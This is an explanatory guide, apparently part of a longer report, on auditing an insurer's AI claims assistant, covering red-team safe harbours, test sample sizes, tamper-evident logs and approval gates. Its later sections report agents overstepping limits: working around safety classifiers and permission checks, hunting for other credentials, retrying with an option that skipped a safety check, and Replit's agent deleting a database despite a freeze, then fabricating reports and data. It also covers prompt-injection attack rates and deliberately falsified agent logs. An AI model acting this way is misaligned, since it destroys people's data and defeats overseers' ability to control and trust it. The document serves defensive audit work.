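Even a harmless test can break a contract, because many AI companies' terms forbid users from probing their safeguards. A company can respond by closing the account or suing. Microsoft, for example, monitors Azure OpenAI for behaviour that may violate its terms, separately from its content filters. An auditor's 50 attempts to obtain a stranger's address would look much like a thief's.

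In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that companies' policies often discouraged outside evaluation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers feared losing their accounts and even future jobs. Companies gave explicit permission only through selective access programmes, which let them choose who examines them.

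The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a public promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. CyberScoop reported that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Some companies make their own promises, such as IBM (2025), which protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith and take care to avoid harm. This wording may not cover someone who only wants to know whether an AI filter is on.

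In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research. It gives companies a standard statement authorising good-faith testing of their AI systems, but it helps a researcher only where the company has adopted it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* notes that clear authorisation may also help distinguish a test from a data breach under some privacy laws. This is another reason for the insurer to use Thornquist instead of a real customer, since no real person's address would leak if the filter failed.

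The insurer doesn't need to wait for its vendor to adopt a public policy, because it can put permission in the contract:

> The insurer may send test messages by any route, at any time and without notice, from accounts that look like those of ordinary policyholders. It will use only made-up customer records, send no more than 200 test messages a day and report any failure within two working days. The vendor will not suspend these accounts, try to identify them or treat them differently. The vendor will obtain the same permission from its model supplier. The insurer may show the results to its auditors and regulators.

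The line about the model supplier is easy to forget. If the supplier's monitoring flags the tests as an attack and the supplier suspends the vendor's account, the claims assistant stops working for every policyholder. The vendor should therefore name someone who does not work on the filter and can confirm to the supplier that a test is genuine.

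## How many tests are enough?

Suppose the insurer sends 25 tests like the one with Mabel Thornquist, and the privacy filter withholds the reply every time. A filter that misses one case in ten would still withhold all 25 replies about 7% of the time.

### The basic rule

If a control fails on a share p of cases, a randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds for the next, the probability that all n tests pass is

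(1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that fails on 5% of cases passes one test 95% of the time, two tests 90% of the time and 59 tests only 4.8% of the time. So after 59 clean tests, the insurer can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more "at 95% confidence". This means that a filter with a failure rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the filter is good.

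To find the number of tests for any other failure rate, the insurer solves (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean tests, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for safety tests of AI models. After n clean tests, the highest failure rate the insurer can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

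| Clean tests, no failures | Failure rate still possible at 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.08% | 0.1% |

If a control passes every test, 3 divided by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

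The draft contract in the first section says that the filter must withhold at least 99% of replies containing made-up customer records in monthly tests. To show this at 95% confidence, the insurer needs 299 tests a month without a failure, which take two days at the limit of 200 test messages a day. If one test fails, the insurer needs 473 tests in total. But a filter that withholds 99.5% of such replies, which is better than the contract requires, would pass all 299 tests only 22% of the time. The two sides should therefore agree in advance how many tests to run and how many failures to allow, to avoid a dispute after a leak.

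A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an AI agent may act without approval, gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate. Over 1,000 actions, that means five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

### The sample sizes auditors use

The accountant in the invented SOC 2 report examined 25 payments, which is a common number. Linford & Co, an audit firm, starts with 25 items when it expects no failures in a population of 250 or more. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, covered seven large audit firms and found samples of 10 to 60 for controls that operate many times a day, though firms seldom used either extreme.

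Even if 25 sampled items show no exceptions, the failure rate could be as high as 11.3%, according to AICPA figures reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. If the insurer makes 10,000 payments above $5,000 in a year, more than 1,100 of them could have gone out without approval. That is the worst case consistent with the sample, not the most likely one, but an insurer that read "no exceptions noted" probably assumed that far fewer had.

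US government auditors use larger samples. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) calls for 45 items with no failures, enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. For tests of legal compliance where the controls look weak, it raises the confidence to 95% and the sample to 58. That is one item too few, since 58 items with no failures only rule out failure rates above 5.03% at that confidence, as *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) calculates for tests of AI models.

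The manual accepts 90% because auditors usually have other evidence about a control, such as interviews and tests of the account balances. An insurer that relies on test messages alone should probably use 95%.

The size of the population hardly affects how many tests are needed. The manual's tables assume more than 5,000 items. According to the manual, the correction for a smaller population is generally slight unless the sample exceeds a tenth of it. A vendor with ten million replies a year therefore needs no more tests than one with ten thousand, if the failures are spread evenly.

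Auditors differ over what to do when a test fails. Linford & Co extends the sample from 25 to 40 after one failure and to 60 after a second. After a third, it concludes that the control isn't working. A pass at any of these sample sizes, taken alone, means the failure rate is at most about 9%, with 90% confidence. But the extensions give a bad control extra chances to pass. A control that fails on 10% of cases passes the first 25 items about 7% of the time and the whole procedure about 12% of the time. GAO/CIGIE tell auditors not to extend a sample and then judge it by the same tables. An auditor who expects failures should start with a larger sample, 78 items if one failure is acceptable or 105 if two are. *CORE-RL* (2026) arrives at almost the same numbers (77 and 105) for certifying AI agents.

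Under the manual, the auditor also counts a sampled payment as a failure if the vendor can't find its approval record and no other evidence can replace it. Without this rule, a vendor could improve its results by losing records.

### Failures that cluster

Random tests work best when failures are scattered at random, but software failures often have a single cause and affect everything on one route or in one period.

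Suppose 2% of requests go through the programming interface used by the call centre, and the vendor forgot to install the filter there. The probability that 100 random requests all miss that route is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. One test sent through it would find the gap. The insurer should therefore list the routes and send at least one test through each before it draws any random sample.

A single test per route finds only a filter that is missing altogether. To find a filter that is present but misses some cases, the insurer needs a full sample for each route. GAO/CIGIE similarly advise that auditors may treat an organisation's offices as one population if they share a control system, but should sample them separately if, for example, local staff can make significant changes to the controls. If three teams at the vendor each configure the filter on their own route, the insurer needs 59 clean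 tests on each, or 177 in all, to rule out a 5% failure rate on every route.

A list of routes will omit any that nobody remembers. The vendor's bill from its model supplier may reveal a forgotten route if the supplier charged for more requests than the known routes sent.

Timing creates the same problem. If the filter is off for one day in thirty, four tests at random times catch the outage with probability 1 − (29/30)⁴, or about 13%. The insurer would need 89 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Testing once a day would take only 30 tests and would certainly find an outage that lasts a whole day. For an outage of one hour a month, even 2,000 random tests might not be enough, so the insurer should ask for the filter's error records instead.

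A hundred tests sent on the same afternoon give good evidence of whether the filter was on that afternoon, but little more evidence than a single test would of whether it was on throughout the year.

Tests can also cluster because they resemble each other. If the insurer writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten ways, the 300 results aren't independent, since a filter that catches one version will probably catch the others. Kaur recommends a standard correction:

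effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 tests provide about as much information as 158 independent tests, and if ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 30. Kaur describes the correction as a rough guide, but it is good enough to show that 30 new questions usually provide more information than 300 rewordings of old ones.

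### Measuring a detector's hit rate

Many detectors miss some cases even when they work as designed. For these detectors, the hit rate, which is the share of cases caught, is more useful to the insurer than a clean run. Seeded tests can measure the hit rate because the tester knows how many cases were planted.

Suppose the insurer seeds 40 replies with made-up customers' details, and the filter withholds 31 of them. The hit rate in the test is 31/40, or 77.5%. Another 40 cases would probably give a slightly different figure, so the insurer should also calculate a range. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the measured rate h, the number of tests n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

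[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of roughly 63% to 88%, which is wide but enough to show that the filter doesn't meet a promise of 99%. With 400 tests and the same hit rate, the range would narrow to about 73% to 81%.

The hit rate also gives an estimate of how many leaks the filter misses in real use. If it correctly withheld 62 real replies last month and catches 77.5% of leaks, there were about 62/0.775 = 80 leaks in all, of which about 18 reached customers. Given the range for the hit rate, the number missed could be from about 10 to 35.

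This estimate is less reliable the less the seeded cases resemble real ones. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector for tools that fail without reporting an error, using faults based on real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, such as a number in the wrong range, but only 6 of 27 in which the text looked plausible but was wrong. A tester would therefore report a hit rate of 83% after seeding only the first kind of fault, or 22% after seeding only the second.

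Software testers have known for years that deliberately inserted faults can differ from real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that inserted bugs may not look like programmers' own mistakes and may have obviously machine-generated variable names. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find the causes of faults in data systems, almost all the real incidents were logic errors that raised no alarm, while the inserted faults were more varied.

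To test the privacy filter, the insurer should take a random sample of ordinary replies and insert made-up customers' details where real ones might plausibly appear. Some replies should contain a full name and address, others only a surname and a description of the damage. A policy number such as TEST-0001 would be a poor seed. If the vendor has had real leaks, the insurer should copy their form.

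Even unrealistic seeds are useful for comparisons. According to *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019), inserting easier or harder bugs changes a tool's measured hit rate, but testers can still use the same bugs to compare two tools or two settings. If the filter caught 38 of the insurer's 40 seeds in March and only 31 of them in April, something has probably changed, whatever the filter's true hit rate is.

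### Attackers and recognised tests

All of these calculations are valid only if the tests are a random sample of the cases that matter. An attacker doesn't choose cases at random. If the filter withholds 99% of replies that contain another customer's details, an attacker looks for the 1% that get through and uses them repeatedly.

The average success rate of attacks can therefore be well below the rate for a particular use. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall, but in 0.0% when the model called tools and 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen. A company that uses the model to operate computers should base its plans on the 4.1% figure.

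Attackers also learn from their failures. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate of attacks on one model, averaged across several defences, was 21.7% for a fixed set of attacks and 41.8% when the attackers could adapt. The fixed set fairly measured protection against the attacks it contained, but it was a poor guide to how well the defences would stop new ones.

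The same caution applies to a perfect score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on another Anthropic model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the basic rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% after 129 clean tests. That limit holds only for attacks like those in the test, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

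Skilled testers can still provide evidence about attackers, but the insurer has to count their work differently. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. The strength of the evidence from that trial depends on how much more often the expert gets past weak filters than strong ones. Suppose the expert gets past weak filters 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the expert fails against the vendor's filter, that result is nine times as likely with a strong filter (90%) as with a weak one (10%). If two such experts working independently both fail, the combined result is 81 times as likely with a strong filter as with a weak one. An expert who gets past 90% of both kinds provides no evidence by failing. The insurer should therefore ask how often the testers succeed against a filter known to be weak. Kaur says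 AI developers almost never report this figure.

The calculation doesn't hold if the vendor recognises the tests. If the filter runs only for the insurer's test accounts, 3,000 clean tests show that it works for those accounts but put no limit on the failure rate for everyone else. Running more tests doesn't help, so the insurer has to make the tests harder to recognise or look at what happened to real customers.

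### Checking every record

A computer can often check every case, which removes the sampling problem. The insurer's bank has a record of all 10,000 large payments, and a short program can check each one for an approval and list any that were approved too late or not at all. If three payments lack approval, the program lists all three, whereas a random sample of 25 would miss all three more than 99% of the time.

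Auditors are slowly moving away from sampling. One firm told the FRC it expected sampling to become a last resort in tests of account balances and transactions. Others said some clients' data wasn't good enough for automated analysis. The FRC expects sampling to remain common in tests of controls.

Automated checks are especially valuable for rare events. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, the more permissive counterpart of Fable 5.1, and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, though that figure counts only the cases the monitoring detected. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

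Matching payments to approvals is easy to automate because a payment either has an approval or doesn't. Leaks of personal details are harder to detect automatically. Suppose the insurer runs a second detector over a million replies, 100 of which contain a leak. If the detector catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other replies, it produces 90 real findings and about 5,000 false alarms. Somebody has to read the flagged replies, or at least a random sample of them. *Outcome Monitors* ran its detector on 53,078 recorded responses from public tools and flagged 0.8% of them, or about 425, but didn't check whether every flag was a real failure.

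The second detector also needs its own seeded tests, and it should work differently from the filter. If both use the same customer list and the list is a month out of date, both will miss the newest customers.

For the payment limit, the insurer should match every payment, since that takes almost no effort and gives an exact count. For the filter, it could send one seeded test a day through each route and have people read a random sample of real replies, including some that the second detector didn't flag. Both checks depend on having the records. The insurer has its own bank statements, but the replies and tool calls are in the vendor's log, and no program can check an entry that somebody deleted or that the system never wrote.

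## How can a log be shown to be complete and unaltered?

To an insurer reading the log, a deleted entry looks the same as one the system never wrote. Cryptography can expose deletions and edits with little overhead, even when the vendor made them. But to find actions that never reached the log, the insurer needs a second record that someone else kept.

### What an entry should hold

A useful entry for the $7,200 payment might look like this. The details are invented.

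| Field | Example | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and number | 14 March 2027, 10:04:12; entry 48,213 | When did it happen, and in what order? |
| User | Policyholder 20731, signed in on the web | Who asked? |
| Versions | Model 4.2, filter rules 17, payment policy 3 | Which model and rules applied that day? |
| Input | Hash of the message; text in a separate store | What did the user write? |
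| Tool call | Pay $7,200 to the account ending 4410 for claim 5518 | What exactly did the assistant try to do? |
| Guardrail decision | Tool-call check: allowed | Did the check run, and what did it decide? |
| Approver | Claims manager 12, 10:03:50, for this amount and payee | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment, reference 77-1093 | What happened in the end? |

A log entry that reads "sent a payment" would be too vague, because it doesn't show whether the money went to the policyholder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this weakness in a draft internet standard on agents' identities. The standard's minimum audit record includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs do not necessarily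 provide sufficient evidence.

Some designs record more than the table lists. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also logs which documents the agent had read, which version of its code was running and which other agent, if any, passed it the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

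It also matters who writes each field. If the assistant fills in the approver's name, the entry shows only that the assistant recorded an approval.

### A hash chain with three entries

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

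In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together. Here are three entries with invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hashed together with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assistant opens claim 5518 | Nothing | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves $7,200 | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Assistant pays $7,200 | b40a | 29f8 |

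Suppose someone at the vendor later changes the approval in entry 2 to $9,200. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets, say, 51d3, but the log still shows b40a. If the person also changes the logged hash to 51d3, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it depends on b40a. Deleting entry 2 causes the same mismatch.

But the person can also recalculate every hash from entry 2 on, which takes a computer almost no time. The new chain is consistent and ends in, say, 8e66. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 29f8, could tell that the log had changed. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry depends on it.

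### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a long chain, an auditor may have to go through all the entries after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a faster method for logs whose keeper nobody trusts. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

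```
                   root
             /              \
        h1234                h567
       /     \              /    \
    h12       h34        h56      h7
   /   \     /   \      /   \
 h1    h2  h3    h4   h5    h6
```

Here h4 is the hash of entry 4, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on. The root depends on every entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 4, the vendor sends the insurer the entry and the hashes h3, h12 and h567. The insurer hashes the entry to get h4, then combines h4 with h3 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h567 to get the root. If this root matches the one the vendor gave the insurer earlier, entry 4 was in the log at that time and nobody has altered it since. The insurer doesn't need to see the other six entries.

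A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged. Suppose the insurer received the root h1234 when the log had four entries. The log now has seven, and the vendor sends the new root and h567. The insurer combines h1234 with h567. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are the same as before.

These proofs stay small as the log grows. Crosby and Wallach used 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. For a log of 9,940 entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes.

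The best-known use of this method is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach's, and the seven-entry example above follows the one in *Version 2.0*.

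### Giving the root to an outsider

None of this restrains a vendor that keeps the only copy of the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that customers still have to trust a company that runs its own append-only log. The vendor therefore has to send each new root to an outside party, who has to keep it and compare it with later ones. Crosby and Wallach insist on this checking because tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log.

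Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer adds by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the last entry. The hash chain and Merkle trees together detected all twenty changes. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log, which required storing the Merkle roots externally, on a public blockchain.

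Publishing the roots of 100,000 entries, in batches of 100, would have cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The insurer probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on whom to trust. For a single customer, a daily email with the latest root would be enough, as long as the insurer keeps the emails where the vendor can't reach them.

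The vendor could still send one root to the insurer and another to a regulator, each from a different version of the log. Laurie and colleagues warn that the operator of a Certificate Transparency log can do this too. The insurer and the regulator can detect it by comparing the roots they received.

If the vendor sends the root only at midnight, it can rewrite that day's entries until then without being caught. Sending the root every hour would shorten this period, but an entry that was false when the system wrote it would still be false.

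### Entries that nobody wrote

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can fail to reveal missing entries. They made the software of aider, a programming agent, falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after the software wrote them.

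Logs can also omit tool calls by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified agent called SWE-agent saved a log that lacked some of the tool calls the model had requested. When SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model, for example because the reply contained several calls at once, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks (software for building and running agents) and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

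Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect changes to a log. When Dai and colleagues altered logs in one place each, the AI model that best distinguished them from the originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Comparing the log with a second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues separately logged the messages between the agent's software and the model, and the programs the agent started. Checking each log against the other revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests used short programming tasks, and whoever runs the system could have falsified the second log too. To check for that, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched exactly.

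The insurer may not have that option for long. OpenAI keeps its copies for 30 days by default and keeps none under zero-retention terms, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). By the time of an annual audit, OpenAI's copies from most of the year would be gone.

### The Copilot logging gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the audit log recording that it had. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he found the fault by accident, while trying to produce log entries to test a product of his own. It was a different fault from the one that exposed confidential emails in 2026.

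The log recorded that a conversation with Copilot had taken place but not the name of the file, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). An employee could therefore have read a confidential file through Copilot, and an investigator who later searched the log for that file would have found nothing.

Korman reported the fault on July 4. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, and Microsoft scheduled the full repair for August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair and found the file details in the log. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), notes no reports of direct harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because the missing log entries would have contained the evidence of harm.

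Korman and Microsoft disagreed over whether to tell customers about the flaw. Korman asked for a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft first refused, saying customers didn't need to do anything. But in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had announced that it would issue CVEs for its cloud services, and heise's *AI assistant* reports that the policy covered critical flaws even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then said it had rated this flaw "important", one level below critical. Korman accepts that the refusal was consistent with the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On August 14, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

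Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so it may have lasted a year or more. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before the repair may have an incomplete log, though nobody has published a count of the missing entries. Customers didn't need to install anything for the repair, but a hospital that had searched its log and concluded that nobody opened a patient's file through Copilot would have had good reason to reopen the investigation.

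Entries can also go missing on their way to the customer. Many companies copy their Microsoft 365 logs into a separate security system. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one missing subscription keeps Copilot's activity out of that copy without producing an error message. Comparing the number of entries in the original and the copy would reveal the loss.

### 10,000 payments and 9,940 log entries

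Suppose the insurer's bank lists 10,000 payments above $5,000 in 2027 from the account that the assistant's payment tool uses. The vendor's log passes verification but contains only 9,940 calls to the payment tool for such amounts.

The insurer should match the two lists entry by entry, by amount, payee and time, because the totals can hide errors that cancel out. If 25 of the logged calls match no payment, then 85 payments have no log entry, even though the totals differ by only 60. The 25 might be payments the bank rejected, or entries for calls that never happened.

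But if every logged call has a matching payment and 60 payments, totaling more than $300,000, are left over, what those payments have in common often suggests the cause.

| The 60 payments | Likely explanation | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the bank in the first days of January | The assistant ordered them in December | Search the 2026 log |
| Fall within three hours on one day | The log was down | Ask for the vendor's outage records |
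| All began with a call to the call centre | That route has no logging | Send a test request by that route |
| Repeat another payment made seconds earlier | A retry paid the same claim twice | Recover the money |
| Came from a staff member's computer | A person used the assistant's account | Check the payment system's sign-in records |
| Have nothing obvious in common | Somebody deleted entries, or some calls bypassed the log | Compare the log with the saved roots |

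If the log agrees with all the roots the insurer has saved, nobody removed the missing entries after those roots went out, so either the system never wrote them or somebody deleted them within hours.

The vendor promised that the system logs every tool call. If the payment system's records show that the assistant sent even one of the 60 payments without a log entry, that promise was false. If a person might have used the account to send an unlogged payment, that payment doesn't prove the promise false.

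The payments with missing entries may still have been approved, and the approval system may have its own record of each one. If that record is lost too, Zhao would call the payment's status undecidable and report the lost record as a separate failing. Zhao's answer more accurately reflects what the insurer knows, but a contract should follow the US government's audit manual and count such a payment as a failure.

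Even a perfect match would cover only payments. The insurer needs the claims database's access log to check which claim files the assistant opened, and it can use the call centre's own copies to check the requests that came from there. The model supplier's bill gives only a rough check on the total number of model calls.

### Sequence numbers and seeded transactions

Numbering the entries helps to distinguish deleted entries from calls that never reached the logging software. Suppose a system makes 10,000 calls but its log has only 9,940 entries. If the entry numbers run to 10,000 with 60 missing, something deleted those entries or failed to save them. If they run from 1 to 9,940 with none missing, the logging software never received the other 60 calls, or somebody renumbered the entries.

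It would be better for the payment system to issue the number, since it handles every payment. The vendor would write that number in the log, and the insurer would include it in the bank reference. Anyone could then see which 60 entries were missing without matching amounts and times. The payment system could also hold each payment until it receives confirmation that the log entry was saved, though claims would then go unpaid whenever the log was down.

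Where no second record exists, the insurer can create one by sending its own requests, then look for them in the log. It might ask for a made-up policyholder's claim file, or pay $5,001 from one of its own accounts to another. In *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, Bertram (2026) recommends that Microsoft 365 administrators run the same kind of test with a single harmless message. He notes that the log may show the user, the time and the files but not the message, so the tester should check every field as well as whether an entry exists.

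Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created an agent, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, and waited 24 hours. Four kinds of action, including changes to an agent's sign-in and logging settings, left no entry. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, and a customer who tested only then would have believed the log was complete, but a retest in November found that entries for two of them were missing again. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog Security Labs still saw those entries only some of the time.

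However, seeded transactions are poor at finding scattered losses. If 0.6% of entries go missing at random, as in the insurer's case, it would take 498 seeded payments to have a 95% chance of noticing any loss. Matching the log against the bank's records finds all 60 missing entries.

### Full logs and private data

A complete log of the claims assistant would put medical histories, addresses and bank details in one place, including information the privacy filter is meant to protect. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for keeping users' messages out of the general audit log: administrators could read them, and so could a thief who took over an administrator's account. The other side in a lawsuit could also ask for any files that the records show Copilot opened, according to Office 365 for IT Pros.

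Logging only a hash of each message is a partial answer. If a policyholder later produces the message, anyone can check whether it matches the hash. But a hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Adding a long random value to the message before hashing prevents this, but the vendor must keep that value secret and not lose it.

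Encryption lets an auditor read some entries and not others. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log holds hashes and basic facts, while the full text of each entry is stored elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys. However, the keys for each batch come from a master key for that batch, so a court that obtained the master key could read the whole batch.

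Separating the text from the log also makes deletion possible. When a policyholder asks the vendor to erase their data, the vendor can delete the encrypted text and leave the hash in place, so the chain can still be verified. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this method. Destroying the keys has a similar effect, but Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this may not satisfy European data-protection law, depending on circumstances such as whether the remaining facts still identify someone.

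Retention limits reduce the harm from a leak, but they delete evidence that auditors need. Microsoft keeps audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which is too short for an auditor who arrives in January to examine the whole previous year. A vendor could keep messages for 90 days and the rest of each entry for 18 months. The auditor could then check a year of approvals, but would need to run quarterly tests of anything that depends on the messages.

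Redaction replaces every name and address in the log with a placeholder, so nobody can use the log to check whether the privacy filter stopped the assistant from giving one customer's address to another. The vendor could also save a random 1% of replies in full, encrypted with a key that only the insurer holds, and delete them after 90 days. The insurer's reviewers could look for leaks in that sample, while anyone who broke into the vendor's log would find only placeholders.

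## How can an approval gate be shown to stop an action?

The log entry for the $7,200 payment shows that claims manager 12 approved it at 10:03:50 and the assistant sent it 22 seconds later. The entry doesn't show whether the assistant would have held the payment if the manager hadn't responded, or whether the manager looked at the claim before approving it. The insurer has to test these separately, because a manager's careful review can't stop a payment that the assistant sends without waiting for approval.

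### What the assistant can do without permission

An approval gate is strong only if the assistant has no way to act without going through it. This depends mostly on the assistant's credentials, the keys and passwords that authorize software to act on other systems. Suppose the assistant's software holds the key to the insurer's bank account and asks a manager before using it. The key works whether or not the manager agrees, so a bug, or another tool that can read the key, could send the money without approval. In a safer design, the assistant can only request a payment. A separate payment service holds the bank key and uses it only after checking that a manager's account approved the payment.

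Agents sometimes look for a way around an obstacle, often while trying to be helpful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. After a sign-in error, one agent searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. A safety check stopped another agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

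The insurer should therefore ask the vendor for a list of every credential the assistant's software can reach and what each one allows. No credential on the list should let the assistant send money directly, record an approval or change the $5,000 limit.

The people who use a gate can also weaken it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had rules that let it run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. At the insurer, a manager might have ticked "don't ask again" for a builder the company often pays, so the vendor should list those exemptions too.

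### Replit's code freeze

Telling an AI agent to ask before acting may not stop it from acting without approval. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software. He had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. SFist (2025) reported that he had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. He had also told it to freeze the code, but came back to find that it had erased the database, according to an account quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

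Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that nobody could recover the database. Replit did recover it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. The simpler explanation is that the freeze failed because it was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database.

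Replit's fixes included separating databases and making it safer to restore earlier versions, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Separation is more important for anyone checking a gate, because an agent that can reach only a development copy can't delete the live data, however it interprets its instructions. Restoring a database only limits the damage after a deletion.

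A customer could check both fixes without risking any data. They could ask the agent to add a harmless, recognisable record while it works on the development copy, then look for that record in the live database. To check the restore function, they could delete a test table and try to recover it.

### Tests of the $5,000 limit

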